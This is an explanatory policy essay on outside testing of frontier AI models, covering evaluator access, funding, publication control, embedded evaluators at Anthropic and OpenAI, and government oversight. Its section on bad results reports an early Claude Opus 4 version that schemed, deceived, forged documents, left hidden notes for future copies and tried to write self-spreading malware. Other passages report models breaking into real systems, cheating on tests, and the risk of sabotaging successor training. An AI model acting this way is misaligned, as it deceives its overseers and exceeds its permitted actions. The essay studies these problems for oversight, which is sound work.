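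Narayan's tone had changed by 12 October, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). An earlier British government response to MPs had gone further, accepting the need for binding rules on the most powerful models and promising to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Britain still had no such law in November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in the country's approach. The MPs praised what the institute had achieved through cooperation but concluded that cooperation could not guarantee access to new models before release.

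The EU has gone furthest towards requiring developers to give outside evaluators access. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, and those who sign it agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most evaluations, appropriate time means at least 20 business days. Signatories must also give evaluators who monitor a model after release access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that pre-release evaluators should get much the same access, and they regard AL1 as the minimum the Code allows.

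However, signing the Code is voluntary, and "appropriate" is open to argument. The Code defines it by reference to best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, so what counts depends partly on what companies already do. If they all give evaluators very little, the standard stays low. Any law would face the same difficulty, because companies could meet a bare duty to allow outside testing by giving a few days of black-box access. Legislators would also have to decide whether the duty covered the model alone or the finished agent with its tools and permissions.

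In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for US legislation requiring outside testing of frontier models. A developer's support for such a law suggests that it thinks it can bear the burden, though large companies can also bear the costs of regulation more easily than small ones. Under voluntary testing, a developer that waits for evaluators may lose ground to one that does not. No single company can fix this problem, but the proposed law would address it.

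Pressure grew in Britain too. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, named independent verification as one of four principles for AI safety. He suggested that the experts doing it might work inside the companies (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, said independent testing before release should become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines.

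The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing the next day. He argued that the leading developers were in the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to their technology if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The autumn dispute partly supports his argument. A British law could have made testing a condition of selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain, but Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations, so the law would have given UK AISI no power to require testing. The dispute also shows how little the voluntary system guarantees. A requirement would be most effective in American law because it would bind most of the leading developers directly, but Congress would still have to decide whether foreign evaluators could do the testing. Instead of requiring testing, Britain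 is seeking international agreement on technical standards and independent verification through its G20 presidency in 2027.

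## How independent evaluators are of companies and governments

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test a model has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. How much this compromises the results depends on who pays, who chooses what to test, who controls publication, and what happens after a bad result. An organisation can be more independent in some of these respects than in others. For instance, METR takes no money from AI companies but has agreed to let them remove confidential information from its reports.

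### Who pays

METR is funded mostly by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no compensation for its evaluations or risk assessments.

AI companies give METR free tokens. METR calls the amount significant and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Whether this counts as payment depends partly on the definition. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists credits for using its models as a form of compensation. Free tokens probably give companies less leverage over METR than fees would, because METR could still pay its staff without them, although long agent tests would become much more expensive.

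OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the result. An assessor who wants more work from OpenAI still has a reason to avoid antagonizing the company. Apollo also markets a monitoring tool called Watcher, so it could lose a customer if it writes a harsh report about a developer that might buy the tool.

Taxpayers fund UK AISI, so it does not need the companies' money, but the British government wants their investment and their help with public services. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Both cover security work and the use of the companies' AI in public services, and the one with OpenAI also covers investment in data centres. A minister who wants that investment may not welcome a damaging test result, though there is no public evidence that a minister has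 interfered with a result.

Evaluators also have ties to each other. UK AISI, one of METR's funders, intended to have METR review AISI's July testing incident.

### Who chooses what to test

METR and Apollo design their own tests, but the developer usually decides which models they see before release. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered open-weight Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Every METR report on an American company's model has therefore depended to some extent on that company's cooperation.

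Sometimes the developer runs the experiment itself and outsiders only review it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI thought the experiment was too demanding for outsiders to repeat, so it asked them to review its methods and results. It changed the final procedure in response to their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting those it did not adopt. This is sensible when only the developer has the necessary infrastructure, but the reviewers still rely on evidence that the developer produced.

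UK AISI sets its own priorities and tests, although, as the autumn's dispute showed, it cannot make a company hand over a model.

### Who controls publication

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing their work, and make anything an unreleased model writes confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect secrets and check facts, but the right of approval also allows it to block a report it dislikes.

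A company may not need to use such a right. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that its relationships with the companies shaped the process, and that it left out some unflattering claims. Outsiders can count redactions if the evaluator discloses them, but not the claims an evaluator chose to leave out.

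UK AISI has recently published results that must have been unwelcome. It named five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in its cheating study, and its account of the July incident embarrassed both companies and the institute itself. Publishing such results is better evidence of independence than a policy document, although the institute may have kept other findings private.

### What follows from a bad result

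Apollo's tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4 produced one of the clearest unfavorable results so far. Anthropic's May 2025 system card reported that this version schemed and deceived so often when deception served its goal that Apollo advised against deploying it either inside or outside the company. The model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malware. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice.

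Anthropic did not release that version. It attributed much of the problem to the model being too willing to follow harmful system prompts, and changed the training to correct this. It released the final model the same month. To show that the fix had worked, it cited its own informal rerun of one of Apollo's tests, in which the final model deceived about as much as other recent frontier models.

The case is a good argument for testing early, while there is still time to change the model. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing advice that made it look bad. But the company decided for itself whether it had dealt with Apollo's objection, and Apollo could not require a second test. It is also unclear how much difference Apollo's advice made, since Anthropic might have found and fixed the fault anyway.

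A critical review can lead a company to revise its reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR then reviewed Anthropic's planned changes and promised another review if the published version differed in important ways. The evaluator was able to check the correction in this case, but it was checking an argument rather than a model.

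Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's directors. The AI commentator Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could also request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some of the worst risks. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and during that time the model could sabotage the training of its successor. The risk also depends on what the company monitors and how it responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by prompting the model.

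In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators this kind of access, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The two companies have since acted rather differently.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees "employee-like access", with company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the material and report their conclusions. The document also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

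A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a separate scope for each, and OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information or delay publication.

| Arrangement | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Six staff; employee-like access; no company veto |
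| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is planned | METR sets priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
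| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described its terms in the most detail. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because the chance to examine such models is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

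Under an unusual rule in Apollo's terms, Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep an awkward remark out of a report. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement.

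In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. By December, Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

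The critics seem right about the promise. The pilots may still produce useful findings, and OpenAI has agreed to plan a broader assessment with Transluce for early 2027. But if Apollo finds no attempts at subversion in the part of the training it can see, that will be weak evidence about the rest.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report was done under older and weaker terms than embedded access, although it appeared in October 2026, five days after Anthropic's announcement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that none of its conclusions changed before publication.

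Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The internal version contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public that made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

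This result is more useful than simply agreeing that risk was low. Reassurance based on a model's limitations stops being valid as models improve, and two more METR publications, on 5 November, suggested that Anthropic's models were improving quickly.

Those two drew on much deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

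The estimate relies on an index that Anthropic uses to track its models' benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration.

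The access also showed that Anthropic's public wording, though accurate, hid how close the company thought AI was to doubling the speed of its research. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the report, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might well be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

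Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a threshold for automated AI research that the company itself sets and had just updated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

Deeper access did not give the public more of the evidence. In October, Anthropic could have suppressed the whole review but removed nothing. In November, when METR had seen far more, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which includes a table of the important evidence METR could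 and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR on the central judgement.

Outside scrutiny can also help before an evaluator reaches any conclusion. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, it came across transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

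### Independence from government

The US centre does not depend on the companies for money, but it has little protection from the White House. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has since been acting director.

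The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the request anonymously in the report, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

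Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry or the president. Others reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre, which has a small budget, more prominence and perhaps more money. The two sides are partly talking about different things. A well-funded centre that reports privately to the White House might give the government excellent advice, but no one else could know what it had found or whether anyone had acted on it.

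The centre seems to have stopped publishing before its reporting line changed, so the new reporting line probably did not cause the halt. But both changes make the centre less useful to the public. The AP compared the centre with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars itself, shares the data and sets national standards. The centre sets no binding standards for AI models, so publication was the main way its tests could put pressure on a developer.

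UK AISI also sits inside a government department, so ministers could in principle restrict what it publishes. Its recent reports suggest that they have mostly not interfered, but this restraint rests on political habit. The promised statutory footing would protect the institute better if the law gave it control over its own publications.

### Proposed rules for evaluators

So far each evaluator has largely negotiated its own terms, so a developer can easily favour the one that asks for least. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare agreements, and evaluators will be able to cite them when asking for better terms. The standard cannot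 force developers to accept those terms.

AVERI, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants audits that cover safety and security practices across a whole company. It has proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles today's outside testing with limited access, and the highest would be strong enough to verify that rival states are keeping an agreement. These levels would make it harder for a company to present brief prompt-based testing as an audit.

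Developers tend to describe a more modest role for outside assessment. OpenAI presents it as a supplement to its own tests, useful for confirming safety claims and finding blind spots. Where outsiders lack the means to run an experiment, OpenAI prefers that they review the methods instead. This is a reasonable account of what each side can do, but it lets the developer decide when an outside opinion is needed. AVERI's scheme and the proposed laws would take that decision away from the developer.

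Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raised a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that talk of auditing is premature. Auditors normally check a company's claims against accepted standards, but AI companies do not yet make claims about loss of control that an outsider could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra argued that companies should make the evidence public so that researchers can work out what good standards would be.

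Six weeks later Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, which shows how hard this will be. Some of the facts most relevant to the danger would also help competitors build more powerful models. A partial solution is to give the full findings to someone outside the evaluation who can act on them. Transluce will send its unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is still part of OpenAI's governance. A public regulator would be more independent of the company, but it would also need to be free to contradict the government that appointed it.
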